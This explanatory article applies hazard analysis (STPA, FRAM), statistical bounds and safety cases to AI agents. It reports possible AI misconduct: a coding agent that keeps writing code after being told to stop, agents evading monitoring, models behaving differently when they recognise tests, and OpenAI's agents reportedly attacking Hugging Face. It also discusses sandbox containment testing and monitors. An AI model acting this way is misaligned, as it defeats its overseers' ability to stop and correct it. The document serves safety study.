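STPA can find hazards that arise without a component failing. It assumes analysts can draw the system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback. Carlucci and colleagues describe its four steps, which work as follows for the refund agent.

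**Step 1: losses and hazards.** A loss occurs when the shop or a customer ends up without money that belongs to them. The hazard is that the total refunded on an order differs from what the shop owes, which leads to a loss if nobody corrects it.

**Step 2: the control structure.** The system has three controllers:

- The support manager sets the refund policy and can switch the agent off. Her feedback is a daily report.
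- The agent sends the command "issue refund" to the payment system. Its feedback consists of customers' messages, order records and payment confirmations.
- The payment system transfers the money. Its feedback comes from the bank.

Each controller also has a control algorithm, which determines its commands, and a process model, which represents the things it controls. The manager's process model might include the belief that the agent follows the refund policy.

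**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** Analysts ask how each command could lead to a hazard in any of four ways. For "issue refund", the answers might be these:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent issues no refund although the warehouse has checked a returned item and the shop owes the money |
| Given | The agent issues a refund for an item that the customer has kept |
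| Mistimed | The agent issues a refund before the warehouse has opened the parcel, which turns out to be empty |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent starts monthly repayments for an item bought in instalments, and lets them continue after the customer has got everything back |

**Step 4: loss scenarios.** Analysts look for reasons why each unsafe control action might occur, such as a refund on an item that the customer has kept. In one scenario, the customer claims in a message that someone at the shop confirmed the parcel's arrival yesterday. The order record shows "return label created", which only means that the customer has printed a label, but the agent issues the refund.

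To prevent this, the analysts write a constraint that the payment system must refund only items that the warehouse has recorded as returned and checked, and only up to their price minus any earlier refunds. Suppose a customer bought shoes for £40 and a belt for £20, and has returned only the shoes. If the agent requests a refund of £60, the payment system refuses, because the limit is £40.

The same constraint prevents refunds on unopened parcels and repayments that continue too long. It doesn't prevent the agent from failing to issue a refund, because it can only block commands. That hazard needs another constraint, such as that the payment system must alert a clerk if the shop has not refunded a checked return within five days.

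### What the agent believed

In the fourth step, the analyst has to say what the language model believed. If the payment system had made the mistake, an engineer could look up its entry for the parcel and see whether it was wrong. For the agent, at least three explanations are possible:

- It accepted the customer's claim that the parcel had arrived.
- It took "return label created" to mean that the parcel had arrived.
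- It had no belief about the parcel, and issued a refund because refunds often followed such messages in its training text.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy. The engineer could mark customers' claims as unconfirmed, rename the entry in the order record, or retrain the model. The engineer cannot tell from the conversation log which explanation is right. If asked for its reasons, the agent will only generate more text, which may not match what caused the command.

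A probe for "the parcel has arrived" could provide some evidence, but even an accurate probe would not show that the model used this information when it issued the refund.

The lack of a fixed meaning for activations therefore makes the error harder to explain, but not harder to prevent. The constraint on the payment system works under all three explanations because it depends on the warehouse record, which has a fixed meaning. A constraint on goodwill refunds to customers who have had a bad experience would be harder to write, because no record shows who deserves one. The shop could limit the amount or have a clerk approve each refund.

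The difficulty of this step depends on the kind of AI. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three systems, none of them a language model. The first uses linear regression to warn doctors of blood poisoning in premature babies, the second learns to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the third generates images from text. The paper found that STPA's concepts and steps could be applied to these systems with some adaptation.

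Developers and users of these systems reported having little insight into or control over the learned representations, so Rismani and colleagues mostly analysed how people build and use the models, rather than the models alone. They suggest using the process model in the STPA diagram to record changes in a model's internal representation, but this does not provide a way to find out what those changes are.

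They also found that it may be unclear what the controller is. The warning system for babies only advises doctors, who are free to ignore it, but it becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to act on its warnings. Similarly, if a clerk has to approve every refund, the shop's agent officially only makes suggestions, but it still controls the refunds if the clerk approves everything without looking.

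### Rules for a calendar agent

Hazard analysis can also supply the rules that a runtime filter enforces. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* to derive such rules for an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The agent can list events, change an event and send an e-mail. In their example, the user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting but reveals the reason in its e-mail.

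To find such problems in advance, Doshi and colleagues list everyone the agent affects and what each of them values, then turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other participants value timely news, so another is a late notification. They look for behaviour that could lead to these losses and write requirements to prevent it. Because a language model may interpret English requirements in unexpected ways, they then turn these into two rules that a program can check:

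1. The details of an event are private from everyone who does not attend it, and so is any information derived from them. An e-mail must not contain information that is private from its recipient, unless the user has confirmed an exception.
2. Directly after each change to an event, the agent must send one e-mail to every participant.

Under the first rule, the appointment's details are private from Bob because he isn't attending, so nobody has to judge whether its title is embarrassing. But the word "derived" makes the rule hard to apply, because the appointment can influence everything the agent writes after reading the calendar. If the agent tells Bob that the user "has a medical matter at noon", the e-mail reveals private information without quoting the title. To decide whether a vaguer e-mail also derives from the title, one would need to know how the model used the title.

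Doshi and colleagues propose ways to avoid this question. The strictest is to block all e-mails after the agent has listed the events. But combined with the second rule, this would prevent the agent from moving any meeting after reading the calendar, which is its purpose. A better option, which doesn't depend on what the model's activations mean, is to remove unrelated events from the model's context before it writes the e-mail. The e-mail then can't reveal the title unless the model has already copied it into something else.

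They tested the approach in Alloy, a language for describing systems formally. Its analyser searches all possible runs up to a certain length. It quickly found runs that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but found none when they were included. The agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants under the rules.

This result applies to the formal description, which contains no real language model and assumes that all data is labeled correctly. Doshi and colleagues want tool providers to supply labels such as "private", and they leave the program that would enforce the rules to future work.

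### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent at a fictional AI company, modelled on public documents from real companies. Their STPA has three controllers: the safety team, the software engineers and the agent. They list 22 unsafe control actions for seven commands. None is of the fourth type, a command stopped too soon or applied too long, probably because commands such as shutting down the agent happen at a single moment.

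One unsafe control action is that the safety team shuts the agent down only after it has produced harmful output. This could happen because the alarm arrives late or the company takes too long to decide. The documents suggest that a person reviews suspicious activity about 30 minutes after it ends. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take another 180 actions in that time. Carlucci and colleagues therefore require the company to be able to detect and stop safety-relevant actions faster than the agent can carry them out, which the company can check by timing both.

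The agent's own unsafe control actions, such as continuing to write code after an engineer has told it to stop, are harder to explain. The analysis links this example to three general causes: too much trust in the process the agent controls, a wrong idea of the task's scope, and a learned tendency to finish tasks. These are again claims about what the model believes or prefers, and its output may look the same in all three cases. A constraint requiring that engineers can always withdraw the agent's access to the code would help whichever cause applies.

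The other two methods look for different problems:

- Systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA) examines a description of how an organisation intends to run a system, and looks for missing responsibilities. In the public documents, it found an officer who may authorise a model's use before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to restrict its use.
- The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) looks for ways in which normal variation in everyday work can combine into a hazard. For example, the agent submits an explanation along with its code. A human reviewer who reads the explanation may then check whether the code fits it, rather than whether the code is safe.

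FRAM also revealed a slower problem. The agent uses the company's existing code as a guide, and its own work gradually becomes part of that code. Over several months, the tests and examples that people use to judge the agent's work may come to contain its systematic mistakes.

FRAM normally assumes that technical components behave with little variation, an assumption Carlucci and colleagues had to drop for the agent. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, which would be false for an agent that tries to evade monitoring.

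The three methods found different things, but Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice. They also expect that other analysts would draw different control structures from the same documents. A language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios, and another instance grouped them into general types. The team reviewed the results but describes these types as candidates rather than a complete list.

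### An STPA of a tool that performs STPA

Using a language model for hazard analysis adds a new source of errors. In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) used STPA to study language models in safety-critical work. They identified risks both in the tool's behaviour and in how people interact with it. They recommend validating the tool's output and training engineers, but say further research is needed to show whether these measures work.

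*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses language models to perform STPA, then applies STPA to tools of this kind. The tool first prompts a model for the losses, hazards and control structure. It then creates a slot for every combination of a command and one of the four types of unsafe control action, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. The tool therefore never skips a combination, but it creates no slots for a controller that the model left out of the control structure.

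In the analysis of the tool, the language model is one of five controllers. The others are a program that checks the text for faults such as vague wording, a program that compares the results of several models, a gate that holds back faulty reports, and the engineer on call. Two of the hazards are that a report goes out with unresolved errors and that a tampered system description steers the tool's analysis.

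Tetteh and colleagues derived 29 principles from this analysis. Twenty-one concern the content (for example, the tool must not invent facts), and the other eight concern the system around the model (for example, the tool must log every call and record which version of the model it used). An engineer can check the logs and version records without knowing what the model represented as true when it generated a sentence.

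They tested the 21 content principles on adversarial inputs they had not used when writing the principles (n = 20). Adding the principles to the prompt raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no such difference. This is evidence that the principles improve the tool's behaviour, but not that its hazard analyses are complete.

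They also had the tool analyse its own design and counted how many of the 29 principles it rediscovered. Two strong Claude models together found 18 of the 21 content principles and all eight of the others, while a weaker pair found 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. The result of an STPA can therefore depend heavily on which model performs it.

However, the count is a poor measure of quality because a program produces it by searching the text for certain phrases. When Tetteh and colleagues varied the principles in the prompt, stronger principles did not consistently increase the count for the eight machinery principles. That count was highest when the prompt contained no principles. An earlier experiment seemed to show a jump to full coverage, but the jump disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings.

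Comparing the results of several models was also difficult. An early version of the tool matched items by their identifiers, so it reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. The current version compares the words in each item, but it still misses many paraphrases, so two lists of hazards can look more different than they are. Its match rates for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints were 43 to 61 percentage points lower than those of a method that matches by meaning.

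### Comparisons between methods and with real incidents

The most direct comparison of two methods concerns an image generator rather than a language model. Rismani and colleagues (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to the preparation of the generator's training data, its combination with safety filters, and its use by artists. They drew on workshops with 15 artists, interviews with eight developers and evaluators, and published sources.

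For the training data, the FMEA found 22 failure modes and the STPA found 22 unsafe control actions. Both methods found that a filter for foreign-language text might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, whose artists might then find the generator less useful. Only the STPA found problems between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the developers to build the right filters. The FMEA could miss this because it started from the steps of the filtering process, while the STPA diagram included the teams as controllers. The FMEA did, however, produce scores for ranking the problems.

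The comparison is limited because the same researcher led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily carry over to the other. That researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, and none of the authors had ten or more years of experience in safety engineering. The study also had no independent list of real failures to compare the results with, so it can't show which method finds more of the problems that matter.

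Past incidents can provide such a list. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to look for threats to the reliability of a service. According to the published account, Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known earlier about the defects they found. This is better evidence that STPA finds real problems, but the study did not involve a language model. The judgement was also made in hindsight, when a general description of a defect is easier to match to an incident.

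None of the language model studies described here appears to have checked its findings against later incidents. Mylius says that other systematic methods might find causes similar to those STPA identifies. The Google pilot cannot show whether they would, because no second team looked for the same defects with another method.

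## How strong a safety claim can be when the state has no fixed meaning

Hazard analysis can show that the shop's agent might refund an item the customer has kept, but not how often it will. The shop needs a safety claim before it lets the agent handle real money. Such a claim states which failures will not happen or will be rare, and under what conditions.

### Four kinds of claim

Engineers can support a safety claim in four ways, and each needs something different from the state:

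- A proof over all states of a physical model, such as the one for the two cars, covers every state the equations describe, however rare. It needs a sufficient state and a failure condition with a fixed meaning.
- A conditional guarantee, such as BarrierSteer's, holds only if a learned component is right. It needs activations that someone can measure, but the meaning of "safe" comes from a classifier.
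- A statistical bound limits how often a failure occurs in a certain kind of use. Testers need no access to the internal state, only a way to tell whether each trial ended in failure.
- A structured argument, known as a safety case, divides a claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The argument itself needs nothing from the state, but the evidence may, because it can include any of the other three kinds.

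These four can't be ranked by strength, because a proof covers rare states that no test would reach, while a test on a real road can reveal that the brakes are weaker than the equations assume.

### What 3,000 trials without a failure show

Suppose the agent issues a wrongful refund with some unknown probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, it is 0.1 per cent. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise it to about 0.16 per cent. (The 59 safe cases that bounded a probe's false alarm rate at 5 per cent came from the same formula.)

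This calculation doesn't depend on tokens or activations, so it works as well for a language model as for a valve. The testers must still judge correctly whether each trial failed. They can compare the agent's refund decisions with the warehouse record, but they need people or a classifier to judge a chatbot's answers. If the judge misses 30 per cent of failures at random, 3,000 trials with no detected failure bound the true failure rate at 0.14 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. If the judge always misses one type of failure, the trials give no bound for that type.

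The trials also have to resemble real use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that testers must draw them at random from the operational profile, the mix of inputs the system will receive in use, and that using the system "randomly" doesn't achieve this. Suppose the testers write 3,000 honest requests and the agent handles them all correctly. If 1 in 50 real customers lies about a parcel and the agent believes a tenth of the lies, it fails in 0.2 per cent of real cases, twice the bound.

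For a chatbot, a trial should usually be a whole conversation. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave as a conversation develops. Messages in one conversation also depend on each other, so 3,000 conversations of ten messages each count as 3,000 trials, not 30,000.

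An adversary can make the bound useless by choosing inputs after testing. If BarrierSteer's test on Gemma-2-9B, with nine fixed attacks and 80 requests, had been 720 independent trials with no successful attacks, the rule would give a bound of 0.4 per cent. That figure could be right for those nine attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded about half the time.

An update has a similar effect, because the trials tested a different program. If the shop rents its model from another company, that company may change the model without the shop doing anything. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn about state that accumulates over time. An agent that keeps notes on its customers may behave differently after a year of notes than it did in tests with an empty memory.

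### Very rare failures

A bound of 0.1 per cent may be good enough for small refunds. For a chatbot with a million conversations a day, it allows up to 1,000 failures a day.

Aircraft need far lower failure rates. Catastrophic failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operating life of all aircraft of a type, which Bloomfield and Rushby translate into about 10⁻⁹ per hour. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that testing alone cannot show that software meets such requirements.

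If a system has run for n hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50 per cent. One way to get this figure is to treat all failure rates as equally likely before the test. The chance of t more hours without a failure is then n/(n + t), which is one half for t = n and one eleventh for t = 10n. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test would have to last about 10⁹ hours, or 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, it would take more than a century.

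Language models can be tested faster than aircraft, because flights happen in real time while a developer can run many conversations in parallel. The three million trials needed to bound the failure rate at one in a million may therefore be affordable. Judging the conversations is harder. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, people have to review about 3,000 false alarms, and a single real failure among the flagged conversations would raise the bound. The test conversations would also have to include one-in-a-million situations about as often as they occur in real use.

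Regulators certify aircraft anyway, because engineers know more about them than the test results show. Suppose engineers are 95 per cent confident, from examining a system's design and construction, that it has no faults. A system without faults never fails, so even before testing, the chance that it will run for 10n hours without a failure is at least 95 per cent. After n hours of testing without a failure, the chance that it will run for another 10n hours without one is at least 96 per cent, compared with 9 per cent (one eleventh) for a system the engineers know nothing else about. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers can then extend the claim in steps. In the first year of service, when few aircraft are flying, engineers may need confidence for only 10⁵ hours, which takes about 10⁴ hours of testing. The experience of that year helps support the claim for the next.

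Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible for AI, because developers arrive at a learned system's behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. The lack of fixed meanings therefore limits statistical claims indirectly. Testers can count failures without understanding the activations, but they would need some understanding of them to claim much more than the count shows.

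IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, its 2010 edition highly recommends probabilistic testing to validate software at the most demanding of its four levels, but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### How sampling can certify a learned safe set

Roboticists use the same statistics to check learned reachable sets. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) studied three simulated cars that can steer but can't change speed. Each car has two position coordinates and a heading, so the state has nine numbers. That is too many to compute the value function on a grid, so they trained a neural network to learn it. Because the network makes errors, some states it classifies as safe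 lead to a collision under the steering controller it supplies.

They check the learned safe set as follows:

1. Draw N states at random from the set.
2. Simulate the cars from each of these states, using the learned controller.
3. Count the runs, k, in which two cars come too close.
4. Choose a small β, and find an ε for which Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, where the sum runs from i = 0 to k and C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i runs out of N.

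At most a fraction ε of the set is then unsafe, with confidence 1 − β. If k = 0, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, the rule for the refund agent. Lin and Bansal use β = 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 0.05, so a sample without failures gives a bound of about 37/N instead of 3/N.

This is a form of scenario optimisation, in which engineers choose a design using a sample of cases and then bound how often new cases will violate the design's requirements. Here they choose how high the learned value must be for a state to count as safe. A lower threshold gives a larger set, but more of its states may be unsafe. An earlier version of the method allowed no failures in the sample, so a few errors by the network could rule out a large region. By allowing some failures, Lin and Bansal increased the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81, while the guaranteed safe share of the set fell only from 99.999 to 99.974 per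 cent.

Conformal prediction gives the same kind of bound by ranking runs. Suppose we record the smallest distance between the cars in each of 999 simulated runs. If a new run comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that its smallest distance is lower than all the others is 1 in 1,000. Lin and Bansal prove that the common version of this method, which keeps the calibration runs separate from the training data, reduces to the scenario approach.

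Both methods give a statistical bound on how often the network is wrong, instead of a guarantee that holds only if the network is right. But the simulator has to predict the cars' movements correctly, and the bound applies only to the distribution from which the states were drawn. If real traffic often passes through the unsafe 0.026 per cent of the set, the collision rate will be higher than that.

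With a language model, the second step is easy because running the model gives the exact continuation. The first step is harder because most points in the space of activations probably don't correspond to any text, so testers can't draw random activations from the safe region. They would have to draw prompts and keep those whose activations the network classifies as safe.

The error rates that Karnik and Bansal measured for BRT-Align can illustrate such a bound. At those rates, 1,000 answers by Llama2-7b to BeaverTails prompts would include 646 that the monitor did not flag, and two of these would be offensive. With N = 646, k = 2 and β = 0.05, the formula gives an ε of about 1 per cent. These counts are estimates, not the results of a certification. Even with real counts, the bound would limit only how often the offensive-language classifier labels unflagged answers to similar prompts as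 offensive.

Gao's alarm thresholds for a language model agent rely on similar reasoning, but they bound false alarms rather than missed dangers. The thresholds did not hold reliably on new tasks.

### Guards around a model nobody trusts

Since tests can't establish very low failure rates and nobody understands the model well enough to make up for that, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend relying on the model as little as possible. They contrast two perspectives. Under the "trustworthiness" perspective, developers try to make the AI component itself reliable through training, fine-tuning and internal guardrails. Under the "dependability" perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, developers surround the component with simpler systems that limit the harm it can do. BarrierSteer is close to the first approach, and the rule that the payment system refunds only returned items is close to the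 second.

A guard needs a model of the world that describes its surroundings accurately enough to show which actions are dangerous. Given the positions of other vehicles, a car's guard can calculate a safe distance with ordinary physics. But finding those vehicles usually takes machine learning, so an error in perception can make the guard's calculation wrong too. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing this dependence by using several different kinds of perception and defining the operating conditions narrowly.

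Bloomfield and Rushby also propose adding guards that check other guards. The first guard may use some AI, a simpler or different system checks it, and the last is conventional engineering that people can analyse fully. The shop could use a second language model to look for suspicious requests, with the payment system's fixed rule as the last guard. A chatbot that gives medical advice has no obvious last guard of this kind, because a conventional program can't tell whether an arbitrary sentence is dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby note that fault tolerance requires well-defined safety requirements, since otherwise nobody can recognise an error.

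For general-purpose AI, they give more weight to resilience, the ability to recover after a failure. The shop can get back the money from a wrongful refund, but resilience is not enough when the harm is irreversible.

Their research agenda begins with new methods of hazard analysis, and they suggest that HAZOP may need guide words such as "is a lie", "is biased" and "is offensive". These would work better for a chatbot's replies than "more" or "reverse" because each names something clearly wrong. People may disagree, though, about which replies each one applies to.

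Bloomfield and Rushby also associate weak assurance with failure rates of about 10⁻³, modest assurance with 10⁻⁶ and strong assurance with 10⁻⁹, and suggest that existential risks might require 10⁻¹². They call these figures speculative. On this scale, 3,000 trials without a failure support only weak assurance.

### A safety case for the refund agent

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, behind filters, therefore doesn't cover the same model after the developer publishes its weights.

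Suppose the shop wants to claim that no more than 1 in 10,000 recorded returns leads to a refund for an item the customer has kept. Its safety case could have three parts:

- The payment system refunds an item only if the warehouse has recorded it as returned and checked. The program that enforces this is short, so engineers can prove it correct.
- No more than 1 in 10,000 such records is wrong. Auditors checked 30,000 records drawn at random and found no errors, which gives a 95 per cent bound of 3/30,000.
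- No other route leads to such a refund. The evidence for this is the list of hazards from the STPA.

The safety case contains no claim about the language model, so it still holds after the model is updated and whatever a customer tells it. It would no longer hold if someone found a new way to get empty parcels past the warehouse staff, because the audit measured the error rate before anyone used that method. The third part is the weakest because no calculation can show that the list of hazards is complete.

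A developer that wants to claim its model is safe to train or release can't leave the model out in this way. In its sketches of possible safety cases for its models, Anthropic calls a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible". It aims for a clear, checkable argument that ideally bounds the probability of catastrophe, and expects a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

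### OpenAI's position on training runs

On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In it, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores for its actions. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

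The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the evidence OpenAI has in mind. Evidence of alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend, includes reviews of the training data and checks on whether the model can detect that it is being tested. To test containment, teams use versions of the model from the training run to attack the sandboxes meant to isolate it. For monitoring, OpenAI wants a live system that detects a high share of misaligned actions and can pause the run. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use.

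This evidence isn't a proof, and much of it isn't a statistical bound either. People who attack a sandbox look for the weakest point instead of drawing trials at random, so 3,000 failed attacks don't show that the next one has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of success. Those failed attacks are still better evidence about determined attackers than 3,000 ordinary runs. The statistics are also less reliable if a model recognises tests, because it may behave differently in trials than in use. The monitor's detection rate is uncertain for new kinds of misbehaviour. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI requires the system to catch known kinds.

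In *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It has also invited outside assessors, including Apollo Research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo will examine: that training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' controls, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that the model has not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends partly on the fourth, because a record without attempts is weak evidence if the monitors can't detect them.

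OpenAI wants international standards to give shared definitions of high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That body would have to decide, for example, how many trials a claim needs and who may judge them.

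### Whether safety cases invite confirmation

A common objection to safety cases is that they start from the conclusion. A team that has to argue that its own system is safe has a reason to look for supporting evidence and to stop once it has enough.

Retesting after trivial changes can distort even simple statistics. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, so a set of 3,000 trials has a 5 per cent chance of no failures. After each set with a failure, the team changes a few words in the agent's instructions, which doesn't affect the failure rate, and runs a new set. The team has a 64 per cent chance of getting a set with no failures within 20 attempts. If it reports only that set in the safety case, its claim will be stronger than the tests support.

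The usual reply is that critics must systematically challenge the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby want assurance cases to undergo "dialectical examination", in which critics look for reasons to reject them. A written argument helps because critics can see each claim and ask for the evidence, including the results of all 20 sets. Bu says OpenAI's guidelines require someone outside the team that wrote the case to write a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. Under the guidelines, any senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run.

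The reply is convincing for errors a critic can find in the text, but less convincing for hazards neither side has thought of. Mowshowitz worries about OpenAI's reliance on listing risks, and doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The dissenter and the leaders with a veto also work for the company that wants to continue the run.

Outside assessors are more independent, but there are limits on what they can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.
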